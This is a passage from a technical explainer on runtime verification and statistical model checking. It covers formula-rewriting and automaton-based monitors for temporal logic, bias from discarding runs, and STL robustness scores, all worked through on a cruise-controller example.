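| 30, 30, 30 | yes: 44 runs, 107 s | yes: 239 runs, 589 s |

The test needs more runs when p is close to the threshold. Separate estimates of p were 0.853 for the second row and 0.984 for the third. Distinguishing 0.984 from the threshold of 0.99 took 1,626 runs. In the first row p was only 0.356, and two failures in two runs were enough to rule out 0.99.

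Each run took about 2.5 seconds to compute. Nearly all of that time went on simulation, so an engineer who wants faster results has to simulate fewer or shorter runs. Starting with a prior distribution concentrated near the right value of p reduced the number of runs from 710 to 255 in one case and from 1,626 to 1,463 in another. But Zuliani and colleagues got that prior by first estimating p on the same model, which itself took many runs.

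The 2010 paper also overstated how many runs a fixed sample size would require. For the estimates to within 0.01, which took the method between 227 and 15,205 runs, it gave the standard Chernoff–Hoeffding bound as 211,933 runs. Zuliani and colleagues corrected this to 23,026 in the 2013 journal version. Their method still needs only about a hundredth as many runs as the corrected bound when p is close to 1, but it needs about two-thirds as many when p is 0.356.

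### Rewriting the formula after each reading

A program could wait until each run has passed the horizon and then apply the definition of BLTL to the whole recording. A monitor can instead work during the run. One way to build such a monitor is formula rewriting, or formula progression. After each reading, the monitor replaces the formula with a new one that describes what the rest of the run must do.

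Let Δ be the time until the next reading, and let ψ* be what remains of a formula ψ after the current reading. A predicate becomes simply true or false. As long as Δ is no greater than the limit b, the rules of Bulychev and colleagues for intervals that start at zero are:

- $G_{[0,b]}\,\psi$ becomes $\psi^* \land G_{[0,b-\Delta]}\,\psi$.
- $F_{[0,b]}\,\psi$ becomes $\psi^* \lor F_{[0,b-\Delta]}\,\psi$.
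- $\varphi_1\,U_{[0,b]}\,\varphi_2$ becomes $\varphi_2^* \lor (\varphi_1^* \land \varphi_1\,U_{[0,b-\Delta]}\,\varphi_2)$.

If Δ is greater than b, the next reading comes too late to count, and only ψ* remains, or φ₂* for "until". The monitor then simplifies the result, such as by reducing "true and ψ" to ψ and "false and ψ" to false. Once the whole formula is true or false, that value is the verdict.

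Run B of the cruise controller, which recovered too late, shows how this works. Write S for d ≥ 5 and R for the recovery rule $d < 10 \rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,(d \ge 12)$. The monitor starts with $G_{[0,8]}\,S \land G_{[0,6]}\,R$ and continues as follows:

| Time (s) | d (m) | What must still hold, counted from the next reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | $G_{[0,7]}\,S \land G_{[0,5]}\,R$ |
| 1 | 12 | $G_{[0,6]}\,S \land G_{[0,4]}\,R$ |
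| 2 | 9 | $G_{[0,5]}\,S \land G_{[0,3]}\,R \land F_{[0,1]}\,(d \ge 12)$ |
| 3 | 7 | $G_{[0,4]}\,S \land G_{[0,2]}\,R \land F_{[0,1]}\,(d \ge 12) \land F_{[0,0]}\,(d \ge 12)$ |
| 4 | 11.5 | false |

At 2 s the gap falls below 10 m, and the monitor adds a deadline requiring the gap to reach 12 m at one of the next two readings. At 3 s the gap is still below 10 m, so the monitor adds a second deadline, while the first has only one reading left. The reading at 4 s is 11.5 m, which misses the first deadline. Because "and" joins all the parts, the whole formula becomes false, and the monitor returns its verdict four seconds before the horizon.

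In run A, the reading at 4 s is 12.5 m, which meets both deadlines. The remaining formula is $G_{[0,3]}\,S \land G_{[0,1]}\,R$. The monitor outputs "true" only at 8 s, because S must also hold at the last reading.

Bulychev and colleagues prove that each rewriting step is exact, meaning that the run from the current reading onwards satisfies the old formula if and only if the run from the next reading onwards satisfies the new one. They also prove that the formula eventually becomes true or false, provided that time and any other quantity the formula limits grow without bound.

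How early a monitor reaches a verdict depends on how it simplifies the formula. Take $F_{[0,2]}\,p \lor G_{[0,2]}\,\lnot p$, a time-limited version of "eventually p or never p", which holds on every run. A monitor that simplifies only "true" and "false" cannot detect this. If p never occurs, it reaches a verdict only at the last reading, although it needed no readings. Without the time limits, it would never reach one. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) proves that rewriting gives exactly the verdicts of three-valued LTL if the simplifier is powerful enough. Others had asserted this equivalence without proof. Amjad and colleagues checked their proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

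When Kosaian and colleagues formalised the rewriting method for MLTL in the same program, they found and repaired several errors and gaps in the published correctness proofs. Their verified algorithm can be exported as working code, which an engineer could use to test faster, unverified monitors.

### Building a three-valued automaton

The second approach does most of the work before any run starts. Bauer and colleagues turn a formula into a finite-state machine that outputs "true", "false" or "inconclusive" after every reading. Their construction uses Büchi automata, which are finite automata that read infinite sequences. A Büchi automaton may have several possible moves at each step, and it accepts a sequence if some choice of moves takes it through an accepting state infinitely often. The construction has five steps:

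1. Build one Büchi automaton that accepts the runs that satisfy φ, and another that accepts the runs that satisfy ¬φ.
2. For each state of each automaton, check whether the automaton would accept any infinite sequence from there. If it would accept none, the state is a dead end. This is the emptiness check, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the automaton.
3. Treat both as automata on finite sequences that accept in every state except the dead ends. The first now accepts a finite run exactly when some continuation satisfies φ, and the second exactly when some continuation violates φ.
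4. Determinise both automata, so that each has exactly one move for every reading. The standard method makes each new state stand for a set of old ones.
5. Run the two side by side as one machine, the product, and merge states that behave identically. This last part is minimisation.

The output follows from step 3. If the second automaton rejects the run so far, no continuation violates φ, and the verdict is "true". If the first rejects it, no continuation satisfies φ, and the verdict is "false". If both accept it, the verdict is "inconclusive".

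The C++ requirement "not spawn until init", under which no thread may start before the set-up is complete, gives a very small machine. Each of the two automata has a start state and one further state, and neither has a dead end. They respond to each event like this:

| What happens | Automaton for φ | Automaton for ¬φ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | stays at the start | stays at the start | inconclusive |
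| init | moves to its second state | has no move and rejects | true |
| spawn without init | has no move and rejects | moves to its second state | false |

Both automata are already deterministic, so step 4 changes nothing, and the finished monitor has three states. Once the monitor enters the "true" or "false" state, it stays there. *LTL3 Tools*, a free program by Andreas Bauer, produces this monitor from the formula a user types in and draws the three states in yellow, green and red.

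In the worst case, a formula of length n may need a monitor with on the order of $2^{2^n}$ states, because the Büchi automata can be exponentially larger than the formula and determinisation can add a second exponential. Kupferman and Vardi proved that some formulas need a deterministic monitor of doubly exponential size, so no other construction can avoid this. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends the construction to a logic for concurrent systems, in which the order of independent actions doesn't matter. For that logic, no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the monitor's size.

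Bauer and colleagues found that monitors were small in practice when they built one for each of the 54 monitorable formulas in Dwyer and colleagues' collection. The number of states was roughly in line with the length of the formula, and every monitor was smaller than the two Büchi automata it came from. Almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. These formulas are short, so longer ones could still produce large monitors. In such cases, a monitor can skip step 4 and keep a list of the states that each automaton could currently be in. This avoids the second exponential but takes more work at every reading.

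The same construction works for a bounded formula if readings come at fixed intervals. With one reading per second, "p within 2 seconds" means "p now, at the next reading or at the one after", which ordinary LTL can express using its "next" operator. A monitor for the cruise controller needs to store only how many readings have passed and how many remain before the nearest deadline, so it needs fewer than 30 states. It can drop the later of the two deadlines that rewriting listed at 3 s, since any recovery that meets the earlier one also meets the later one.

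When readings can come at any moment, an exact automaton may not exist. Bulychev and colleagues point out that even the bounded part of their logic can express properties that no deterministic timed automaton (a finite automaton with a fixed set of clocks) can. Their group's earlier method, described in *Monitor-Based Statistical Model Checking for Weighted Metric Temporal Logic*, therefore sometimes used two approximate monitors, one too strict and one too lenient. The approximations were usually close, but for one random formula with 15 "until" or "release" operators ("release" is the dual of "until"), they narrowed the satisfaction probability only to between 0 and 0.97, while rewriting narrowed it to between 0 and 0.05.

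Bulychev and colleagues also compared the methods on a wireless protocol in which devices share a channel and sometimes collide by transmitting at the same moment. The property required every device that collided during the first 10,000 time units to send again within 4,000. The automaton was exact here, so the comparison concerned only the computation each method needed. With two devices, the automaton had a size of 230 and the check took less than a second, compared with 55 seconds for rewriting. With five devices, its size was 123,800 and the check took 20 minutes, compared with six and a half for rewriting. With six devices, the automaton gave no result, while rewriting finished in under ten minutes with formulas of average size about 30. An automaton is therefore the better choice when it is small, since each reading then takes only one table look-up, but rewriting is safer for long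 formulas and irregular timing.

### Stopping a run early

Both kinds of monitor can report a verdict before the horizon, and the simulator can then stop the run. This saves computing time roughly in proportion to the simulated time skipped. Run B can stop at 4 s, which saves half the run, but run A has to continue to 8 s.

How much time early stopping saves depends on the property and on p. A run can violate an "always" property early but can satisfy it only at the end, so early stopping helps most when many runs fail. In the fuel-controller model with the most frequent faults, 64% of runs failed. If violations came at a constant rate, early stopping would cut the average run from 101 simulated seconds to about 62. With the rarest faults, more than 99% of runs succeeded, so early stopping would save almost nothing. For an "eventually" property, only successful runs can stop early.

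Stopping a run early does not bias the estimate. Once the monitor returns "true" or "false", the rest of the run cannot change the verdict, so the run adds the same 0 or 1 to the count as it would at full length. This holds only for the verdict, so if the engineer also wants the smallest gap over the full 8 seconds, the run has to continue.

Discarding runs that have no verdict yet can bias the estimate, because the remaining runs may not be typical. Zuliani and colleagues warn about this for runs whose clock advances very slowly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs are easy to simulate, and 95% of them satisfy the property. The other 100 contain so many mode switches that they exceed the computing limit, and only 40% of them would have satisfied it. The true share is 0.895, but discarding the slow runs gives an estimate of 0.95.

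The estimate can be biased even if the interruptions have nothing to do with the system. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cruise-controller runs satisfy the property, and the other 100 all get the verdict "false" by 5 s. At 6 s a shared computer kills half of the jobs that are still running, chosen at random. The failed runs have already finished, so all 450 killed runs are ones that would have satisfied the property. If the engineer discards them, the estimate is 450 out of 550, or 0.82, instead of 0.9. Replacing them with fresh runs doesn't help, because the same thing happens to the replacements. The engineer has to complete the killed runs, for instance by restarting each one with its original random seed, which reproduces the same run.

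A similar bias can arise when many runs execute in parallel and the statistical procedure stops as soon as it has enough results. For an "always" property, failures tend to finish first, so counting results as they arrive gives too many failures at the start, and the procedure may stop on that evidence. Counting results in the order the runs began avoids the problem.

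## How does signal temporal logic turn a yes-or-no verdict into a score?

Runs A and B of the cruise controller differ by one metre in one reading, but a monitor returns "true" for A and "false" for B. The monitor first replaces each gap in metres with the truth value of a predicate, which discards the margin. Computing a robustness score instead keeps each margin as a number and uses these numbers to evaluate the rest of the formula.

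### The syntax of signal temporal logic

An STL formula describes signals, which are quantities that have a value at every moment of a run. Its grammar is close to that of BLTL:

$$\varphi ::= f(x_1,\dots,x_n) \ge 0 \;\mid\; \lnot\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \land \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\,U_I\,\varphi_2$$

The predicates in the overview by Maler and Ničković compare one variable with a constant. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, write every predicate as f ≥ 0, where f is a real-valued function of the signals. For "the gap d is at least 5 metres", f is d − 5. A predicate can also combine several signals, so "the gap is at least the distance covered in two seconds" becomes d − 2v ≥ 0, where v is the speed.

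The interval $I$ can start later than zero, so $F_{[3,5]}\,p$ requires $p$ to hold at some moment between 3 and 5 seconds from now. "Or", "if … then", "eventually" and "always" are abbreviations, as in BLTL.

### The rules for the score

Donzé and Maler write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. "Not" then becomes a minus sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. The truth value of a predicate is the sign of f. To get the score, they keep f itself instead of its sign and leave every other rule as it was. If ρ(φ, t) is the score of φ at time t, the rules are:

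$$\rho(f \ge 0,\,t) = f(x_1(t),\dots,x_n(t)), \qquad \rho(\lnot\varphi,\,t) = -\rho(\varphi,\,t)$$

$$\rho(\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2,\,t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big), \qquad \rho(\varphi_1 \lor \varphi_2,\,t) = \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)$$

$$\rho(G_I\,\varphi,\,t) = \min_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi,t'), \qquad \rho(F_I\,\varphi,\,t) = \max_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi,t')$$

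$$\rho(\varphi_1\,U_I\,\varphi_2,\,t) = \max_{t' \in t+I}\, \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\; \min_{t \le t'' < t'} \rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big)$$

A predicate's score is the margin by which it holds or fails, so d ≥ 5 scores 4 when the gap d is 9 m and −2 when it is 3 m. Negation flips the sign. An "and" takes the lower of its parts' scores because both parts must hold, while an "or" takes the higher because one is enough. "Always" works like a long "and" and takes the lowest score in its time interval, while "eventually" works like a long "or" and takes the highest.

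"Until" combines the two. For each moment t′ at which φ₂ might hold, the inner minimum finds the weakest link, which is either φ₂ at t′ or φ₁ at some moment before it. The outer maximum then picks the t′ with the strongest weakest link. Take "the gap stays at least 5 m until it reaches 10 m, within 2 seconds", evaluated at 2 s in run A, where the next three readings are 9, 7 and 12.5 m:

- If t′ is 2 s, only the second predicate counts, and it scores 9 − 10 = −1.
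- If t′ is 3 s, the second predicate scores −3 and the first scores 4 at 2 s, so the minimum is −3.
- If t′ is 4 s, the second predicate scores 2.5 and the first scores 4 and 2 at the two earlier readings, so the minimum is 2.

The "until" therefore scores 2, because the gap came within 2 m of the 5 m limit before it cleared 10 m by a larger margin.

Published definitions differ slightly on when φ₁ must hold. The rule above includes the current moment t but not t′. Tumova and colleagues include both in the score, while the basic "until" in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) includes neither. With one reading per second, this choice can change both the score and the verdict.

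### The scores of runs A and B

In the cruise-controller property, φ₁ keeps the gap at 5 m or more, and φ₂ is the recovery rule. The "if … then" in φ₂ is short for "the gap is at least 10 m, or it reaches 12 m within 2 seconds", so its score is the larger of d − 10 now and the best d − 12 in the next 2 seconds. For run A, this gives:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
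| d (m) | 14 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 12.5 | 13 | 11 | 10.5 | 12 |
| d − 5 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7.5 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 7 |
| d − 12 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Best d − 12 within 2 s | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
| d − 10 | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | | |
| Score of the "if … then" | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | | |

The score of φ₁ is 2, the smallest value of d − 5, which occurs at 3 s. The score of φ₂ is 0.5, the smallest value in the last row, which occurs at 2 s. That 0.5 comes from the predicate d ≥ 12 at 4 s, when the gap of 12.5 m ends the alarm raised at 2 s. The whole property joins φ₁ and φ₂ with "and", so run A's score is the smaller of the two, min(2, 0.5) = 0.5.

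In run B, the gap at 4 s is 11.5 m, so d − 5 falls to 6.5 there and φ₁ still scores 2. For the alarm at 2 s, the best d − 12 is now −0.5 and d − 10 is still −1, so the "if … then" scores −0.5. The score of the "if … then" at 4 s falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and at the other moments it stays the same. Therefore φ₂ scores −0.5, and so does run B. In both runs, the value of d − 12 at 4 s determines the score.

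The score also distinguishes between runs with the same verdict. A run with a constant gap of 30 m scores 20, while run A scores 0.5. If the car instead follows run A up to 3 s, hits the car in front at 4 s and stays there, φ₁ scores −5 and φ₂ scores −10, so the run scores −10. The recovery rule determines this score because a gap of zero is 10 m short of the point where the rule stops applying.

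These scores are in metres, because a score has the unit of its predicates. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model racing car that comes within 1 m of a wall, which gives it a robustness of 1. Measuring the gap in centimetres would multiply every score by 100 without changing any verdict. If one predicate is in metres and another in metres per second, the minimum picks the smaller number regardless of unit, so the engineer has to choose scales that make the two comparable.

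### What the sign and the size guarantee

A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it violates it. The proof is by induction on the formula. A predicate f ≥ 0 has score f, so it is true when its score is positive and false when its score is negative. Negation reverses both the sign and the verdict. The score of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' scores. If that score is positive, both parts have positive scores and are true, and if it is negative, at least one part has a negative score and is false. "Or" takes the larger score instead, and a similar argument applies. The temporal operators apply these same two operations to scores at many moments.

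A run that scores zero may satisfy or violate the property. If the gap at 4 s were exactly 12 m, the run would score 0 and satisfy the property, which requires at least 12 m. If the property required more than 12 m, the run would still score 0 but violate it. Fainekos and Pappas explain that a distance of zero puts a point on the edge of a set without showing whether the edge belongs to the set. Donzé and Maler count zero as positive. That gives the right verdict for d ≥ 12 when the gap is 12 m, but the wrong one for its negation, which also scores 0.

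Scores of exactly zero can be common. In the fuel-controller study by Zuliani and colleagues, a run fails if the fuel flow equals zero for a full second. The predicate "fuel flow = 0" means "at least 0 and at most 0", so its score is minus the size of the flow, which is never above zero. The score of the whole run is then the peak fuel flow in the one-second window where that peak is lowest. A failing run therefore scores exactly 0, and no run can score lower, so a program that counted only negative scores as failures would find none. An engineer can avoid this by replacing "equals zero" with "is below some small positive flow", or by computing the yes-or-no verdict alongside the score.

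The size of the score provides the second guarantee. If a run scores r, and no predicate's value changes by as much as |r| at any moment, the verdict stays the same. Donzé and Maler state this as a reformulation of a result by Fainekos and Pappas. It follows from an inequality for any two lists of numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$:

$$\big|\max_i a_i - \max_i b_i\big| \;\le\; \max_i |a_i - b_i|$$

To see why it holds, suppose the first list has the larger maximum, $a_k$. The second list's maximum is at least $b_k$, so the maxima differ by at most $a_k - b_k$. The same inequality holds for minima, and negating two values does not change the size of their difference. So none of the rules can enlarge a change. If every predicate's value changes by at most e, where e is smaller than |r|, the score also changes by at most e. The score therefore keeps its sign, and by the first guarantee the run keeps its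 verdict.

For the cruise controller, any run whose readings all differ from run A's by less than 0.5 m also satisfies the property. So if the sensor's error was always below 0.5 m in run A, the true gaps at the logged times satisfied the property too. A sensor error that small cannot explain run B's failure.

Fainekos and Pappas point out that a single simulation can cover infinitely many runs. Suppose an engineer can show that every starting state in some region leads to a signal within δ of the simulated one. If the simulated run scores more than δ, all of those runs satisfy the formula. This guarantee depends on how far the signals' values differ at each moment. A short delay can change those values a lot, so Donzé and Maler define a separate score for shifts in time.

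### The true distance to the opposite verdict

The second guarantee gives a safe radius around a run, but the largest safe radius may be bigger. Fainekos and Pappas measure the distance between two signals as the greatest difference between them at any one moment. The largest safe radius is then the distance from the run to the nearest signals with the opposite verdict. They give this distance a positive sign if the run satisfies the formula and a negative sign if it violates it, and call the result the robustness degree.

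Calculating the degree directly requires the set of all signals that satisfy the formula, and in general nobody can write that set down. For finite sampled runs, a program could in principle build it by trying every combination of predicates at every reading, but Fainekos and Pappas consider this impractical. They use the recursive score as an estimate instead and prove that its size never exceeds that of the degree:

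$$|\text{robustness score}| \;\le\; |\text{robustness degree}|$$

This requires each predicate's value to be the distance from the current state to the boundary of the region where the predicate holds, with the sign showing whether the state is inside or outside. For d ≥ 5, that signed distance is d − 5, so the two definitions of the score agree. They can differ when a predicate combines several signals. In Donzé and Maler's example $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2 \ge 0$, moving the point $(x_1, x_2)$ by one unit can change the left side by up to √5, or about 2.24. If the left side equals 1, the point is therefore only about 0.45 from the boundary. Dividing the left side by √5 gives the correct distance.

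Even with true distances, the score can underestimate how far a signal is from violating the formula. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that is always 0 and a formula that requires it to stay, at every moment, between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The value 0 is 1 away from the nearest edge of each interval, so each part scores 1, and so does the "or". But together the intervals cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal has to move by 2 to violate the formula.

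In another of their examples, the signal must at every moment be at least 0 or at most 0. Every signal satisfies this formula, so the robustness degree is infinite. But the constant signal 0 lies on the edge of both regions, so it scores 0. Out of context, that score would suggest that the run came close to violating the formula.

"Until" can cause the same problem. Fainekos and Pappas work out the robustness degree for "p until q" on traces with only two readings, where p means "between 1 and 2, inclusive" and q means "at least 0 and below 1". For the readings 1 and 0.5, the degree is 0.5, because the second reading would have to rise to 1 or fall below 0 to violate the formula. The score is 0, because the first reading lies on the border between p and q. But crossing this border doesn't violate the formula, since a first reading just below 1 satisfies q and completes the "until" at once.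 For the readings 1.7 and 1.3, the degree and the score are both −0.3.

Two facts about distances explain these results. A signal violates "p and q" if it violates either part, so the violating signals form the union of two sets. The distance from a point to a union is the smallest of the distances to each set, so the minimum rule gives the exact distance. A signal violates "p or q" only if it violates both parts, so the violating signals form an intersection. The distance to an intersection is at least the largest of the distances to each set, and can be greater, so the maximum rule gives only a lower bound.

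Fainekos and Pappas use this to show that the score equals the degree for two kinds of formula. If a formula contains only predicates, negated predicates, "and" and "always", the two are equal on every run that satisfies it. If it contains only predicates, negated predicates, "or" and "eventually", they are equal on every run that violates it. The requirement that the gap stay at least 5 m is of the first kind, so run A's score of 2 on that part is the exact distance to failure.

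The two can also agree outside these groups. The full cruise-controller property mixes "always" with "or" and "eventually", but lowering run A's reading at 4 s by slightly more than 0.5 m makes the run violate it. By the second guarantee, no change smaller than 0.5 m can do this, so the distance is exactly 0.5 m. Similarly, raising run B's reading at 4 s by 0.5 m makes that run satisfy the property.

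### Measuring how far the formula would have to move

Another line of work, which began in 2008, keeps the run fixed and measures how much the formula would have to change for the run to satisfy it. Rizk, Batt and colleagues (2011) developed this approach in *Continuous valuations of temporal logic specifications with applications to parameter optimization* for biology, where the formula often describes an experimental result that the researcher wants a model to reproduce. Their method replaces chosen constants in the formula with variables and computes all the values for which the run satisfies the new formula. The violation degree is the distance from the original constants to the nearest of those values.

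For example, suppose a formula requires a compound's concentration to eventually exceed 20, but it peaks at 15 in the simulation. The run would satisfy the formula for any threshold below 15, so the violation degree is 5. For run B, the smallest change to the gap thresholds that would satisfy the formula is lowering the recovery mark from 12 to 11.5 m, so the violation degree is 0.5, the same size as the robustness score.

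The two approaches can give different numbers. In another example by Rizk and colleagues, a concentration must vary by at least 10, but it only ranges from 10 to 15. The required amplitude would have to fall by 5 to match the run. Alternatively, the run would meet the original requirement if its peak rose by 2.5 and its trough fell by 2.5, so the distance between signals is 2.5.

The violation degree is zero for every run that satisfies the formula, so run A and a run with a constant gap of 30 m both get 0. This is enough for Rizk and colleagues, who mainly wanted to find reaction rates that make a model fit observations, because their search can stop when it finds a fit. They ran the search on a model of the yeast cell cycle with 8 unknown parameters and a model of a signalling cascade with 30. An engineer who wants to know how safe the successful runs are needs the robustness score.

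### Continuity and neural controllers

The proof of the second guarantee shows that the verdict stays the same and also limits how much the score can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by δ moves its output by at most Lδ. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, prove that if every predicate function in an STL formula is Lipschitz, then so is the score as a function of the signal. Their proof goes through the formula rule by rule and shows that the largest constant among the predicates is a Lipschitz constant for the whole formula. The cruise controller's predicates all have constant 1. Runs A and B differ by at most 1 m, and their scores differ by exactly 1, the most the theorem allows.

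When the predicates are not distances, dividing by the Lipschitz constant L corrects for this, so a run with score ρ keeps its verdict under any change smaller than |ρ|/L. Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, used this bound to steer robots. They took one demonstration that satisfied the formula and drew a tube of radius ρ/L around it. A filter then adjusted the robot's control inputs to keep its path inside the tube, where every path satisfies the formula. The method worked in randomised tests.

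The width of the tube depends on how the engineer measures each predicate. To prove that every predicate has a Lipschitz measure, Akella and colleagues use the negative of the distance to the region where the predicate holds. That measure is zero inside the region, so it would give a tube with no width. A useful tube needs a measure that keeps growing inside the region, as d − 5 does.

The score's continuity is particularly useful for neural controllers, which engineers often train and test in a simulator before putting them in a real machine. The real machine never behaves exactly like the simulator, and a tiny difference can flip a yes-or-no verdict. But if the difference between the simulated and real trajectories is limited, so is the drop in the score.

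Suppose 990 of 1,000 simulated runs satisfy the cruise-controller property, and 950 of those score above 0.4. Suppose also that, under the same traffic and noise, the real car's gap always stays within 0.4 m of the simulated gap. Then at least those 950 runs would also succeed on the real car. The other 40 might not, and from the verdicts alone we could not tell which runs they were or how many there were.

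Cleaveland and colleagues prove a result of this kind for neural controllers. They calculate a measure of risk from the scores in a simulator and show that the risk in a second system can exceed the simulator's only by an amount that depends on how far apart the two systems' trajectories are. They tried the method on a small racing car that senses walls with a laser scanner and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. For systems that satisfy certain stability or continuity conditions, they could calculate a limit on the difference between trajectories. For more general systems, they estimated this limit from sampled trajectories, so the result depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

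The theorem limits how fast the score changes with the trace, but not how fast the trace changes with a disturbance to the system. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints* (2025) gives the combined constant for linear systems as the largest constant among the predicates multiplied by a measure of how strongly a disturbance moves the trajectory. If that measure is 3 for some car, a run with a score of 0.5 m can withstand any disturbance smaller than about 0.17.

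With a neural controller, the second number may be very large or hard to bound. A slight change in a sensor reading can make the network accelerate instead of brake, and the gap a few seconds later may differ by many metres. A high score on one run therefore does not show that the controller would satisfy the formula under slightly different conditions. Das and colleagues define resilience as the largest disturbance that a system can undergo from a given starting state while still satisfying its formula. They compute a lower bound on it by combining the score with limits on how far a disturbance can push the trajectory. Their main results are for linear systems, and extending them to nonlinear systems requires further assumptions about the dynamics.

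## How is the score computed from a run that is sampled and unfinished?

A simulator may log a thousand readings a second, and a program that applied the recursive rules literally would process each reading again for every time window that contains it. Better algorithms process each reading only a few times. Missing data is another problem, because a monitor used during a run doesn't yet have the later readings, and no monitor has a record of what happened between one reading and the next.

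### Working up from the predicates

A formula's parse tree has the predicates at the bottom, and each operator sits above the subformulas it applies to. In *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013) start at the bottom and compute a signal for each subformula, which gives that subformula's score at every moment of the run. Each operator takes the signals below it and produces a new one. The true-or-false monitors that Donzé and Maler describe work up the tree in the same way, but their signals hold truth values instead of scores.

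For the cruise controller, the program computes the margins d − 5, d − 10 and d − 12 at every reading, then combines them one operator at a time into a signal for the whole formula. The run's score is that signal's value at time 0.

Computing "not", "and" or "or" takes one pass through the readings. The temporal operators are harder to compute because each of their values depends on a whole window. In a 100-second run with 1,000 readings a second, a 2-second window contains about 2,000 readings, so searching every window from scratch would take about 200 million comparisons for a single "eventually within 2 seconds".

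Donzé and colleagues adapted an algorithm by Daniel Lemire whose running time does not depend on the length of the window. To find a moving minimum, it keeps only readings that could still be the smallest in some window. It stores them in a double-ended queue, a list that allows removal at both ends. When a new reading arrives, the program removes from the back of the queue every earlier reading that is at least as large, because the new one will stay in the window longer. It then adds the new reading at the back. It also removes the reading at the front once that reading is too old for the window. The queue is always in increasing order, so the minimum is at the front.

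Here is the queue for the gap in run A, with a window of 2 seconds, or three readings:

| New reading | Removed | Queue afterwards (m) | Smallest gap in the window (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m at 2 s | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 m at 3 s | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 12.5 m at 4 s | nothing | 7, 12.5 | 7 |
| 13 m at 5 s | nothing | 7, 12.5, 13 | 7 |
| 11 m at 6 s | 7 (too old), then 13 and 12.5 (larger) | 11 | 11 |

A single new reading can remove many old ones, but a run with n readings needs at most 2n comparisons. This is because each comparison either removes a reading, which can happen only once per reading, or ends the search for that step. In the example above, the limit is 200,000 comparisons instead of 200 million. For a moving maximum, the program does the same with the order reversed.

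"Until" with a time interval looks more difficult, but Donzé and colleagues prove that simpler operators give the same score:

$$p\,U_{[a,b]}\,q \;\;\text{scores the same as}\;\; F_{[a,b]}\,q \,\land\, G_{[0,a]}\,(p\,U\,q)$$

The program computes the "until" on the right, which has no time limit, in one backward pass. It uses the queue to compute the other two operators.

### How long the computation takes

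Donzé and colleagues join the readings with straight lines, so a score can change between readings. Where two of these lines cross, the smaller of the two signals needs an extra point, so each "and" or "until" can multiply the number of points. The running time is proportional to the length of the run, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with how deeply these operators are nested. Donzé and colleagues give a family of formulas in which each further layer doubles the number of points.

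They also tried random formulas of up to 20 levels on random signals of 1,000 points. The number of points grew by about 12% per level on average, but some 20-level formulas produced over 10,000 times as many points as the original signal. They expect requirements written by people to cause less growth, because deeply nested temporal operators are hard to understand. A program that evaluates the formula only at fixed time steps avoids this growth, since no level of the tree can have more points than there are steps.

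Their program, part of a toolbox called Breach, was much faster on long signals than DP-TaLiRo, an earlier program based on dynamic programming:

| Operator | Points in the signal | DP-TaLiRo (s) | Breach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F_{[1,2]}$ | 100 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| $F_{[1,2]}$ | 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.019 |
| $F_{[1,31]}$ | 100,000 | 27.3 | 0.021 |
| $U_{[1,2]}$ | 100,000 | 486 | 0.228 |
| $U_{[1,31]}$ | 100,000 | 505 | 0.222 |

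Making the window 30 times as long barely changed Breach's times. DP-TaLiRo also computes the distance from each reading to the region where the predicate holds, which Breach does beforehand, but for the simple predicates in this test that extra work cannot explain the difference between the two tools' times. Breach took about 2.5 seconds on 100,000 points for a formula with 50 nodes in its tree, so for most simulators scoring a run takes little time compared with producing it.

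### The scores an unfinished run can still reach

A run that has not reached the horizon does not yet have a single score. In *Robust online monitoring of signal temporal logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2017) instead report the interval from the lowest to the highest score that any continuation could produce. Computing this interval requires the range of each signal, which is usually known from physical limits.

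The rules for intervals follow those for ordinary scores. At a moment the monitor already has data for, a predicate's interval contains only its score. At a later moment, the interval covers every score the signal's range allows. For example, if the gap d is always between 0 and 100 m, the predicate d ≥ 5 gets the interval from −5 to 95. "Not" swaps the two ends and changes their signs. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the lower ends and the smallest of the upper ends, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest of each.

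With a gap between 0 and 100 m, the cruise controller's two runs have these intervals:

| Latest reading (s) | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 9 | −10 to 9 |
| 1 | −10 to 7 | −10 to 7 |
| 2 | −10 to 4 | −10 to 4 |
| 3 | −10 to 2 | −10 to 2 |
| 4 | −10 to 0.5 | −10 to −0.5 |
| 5 | −10 to 0.5 | −10 to −0.5 |
| 6 | −5 to 0.5 | −5 to −0.5 |
| 7 | −5 to 0.5 | −5 to −0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

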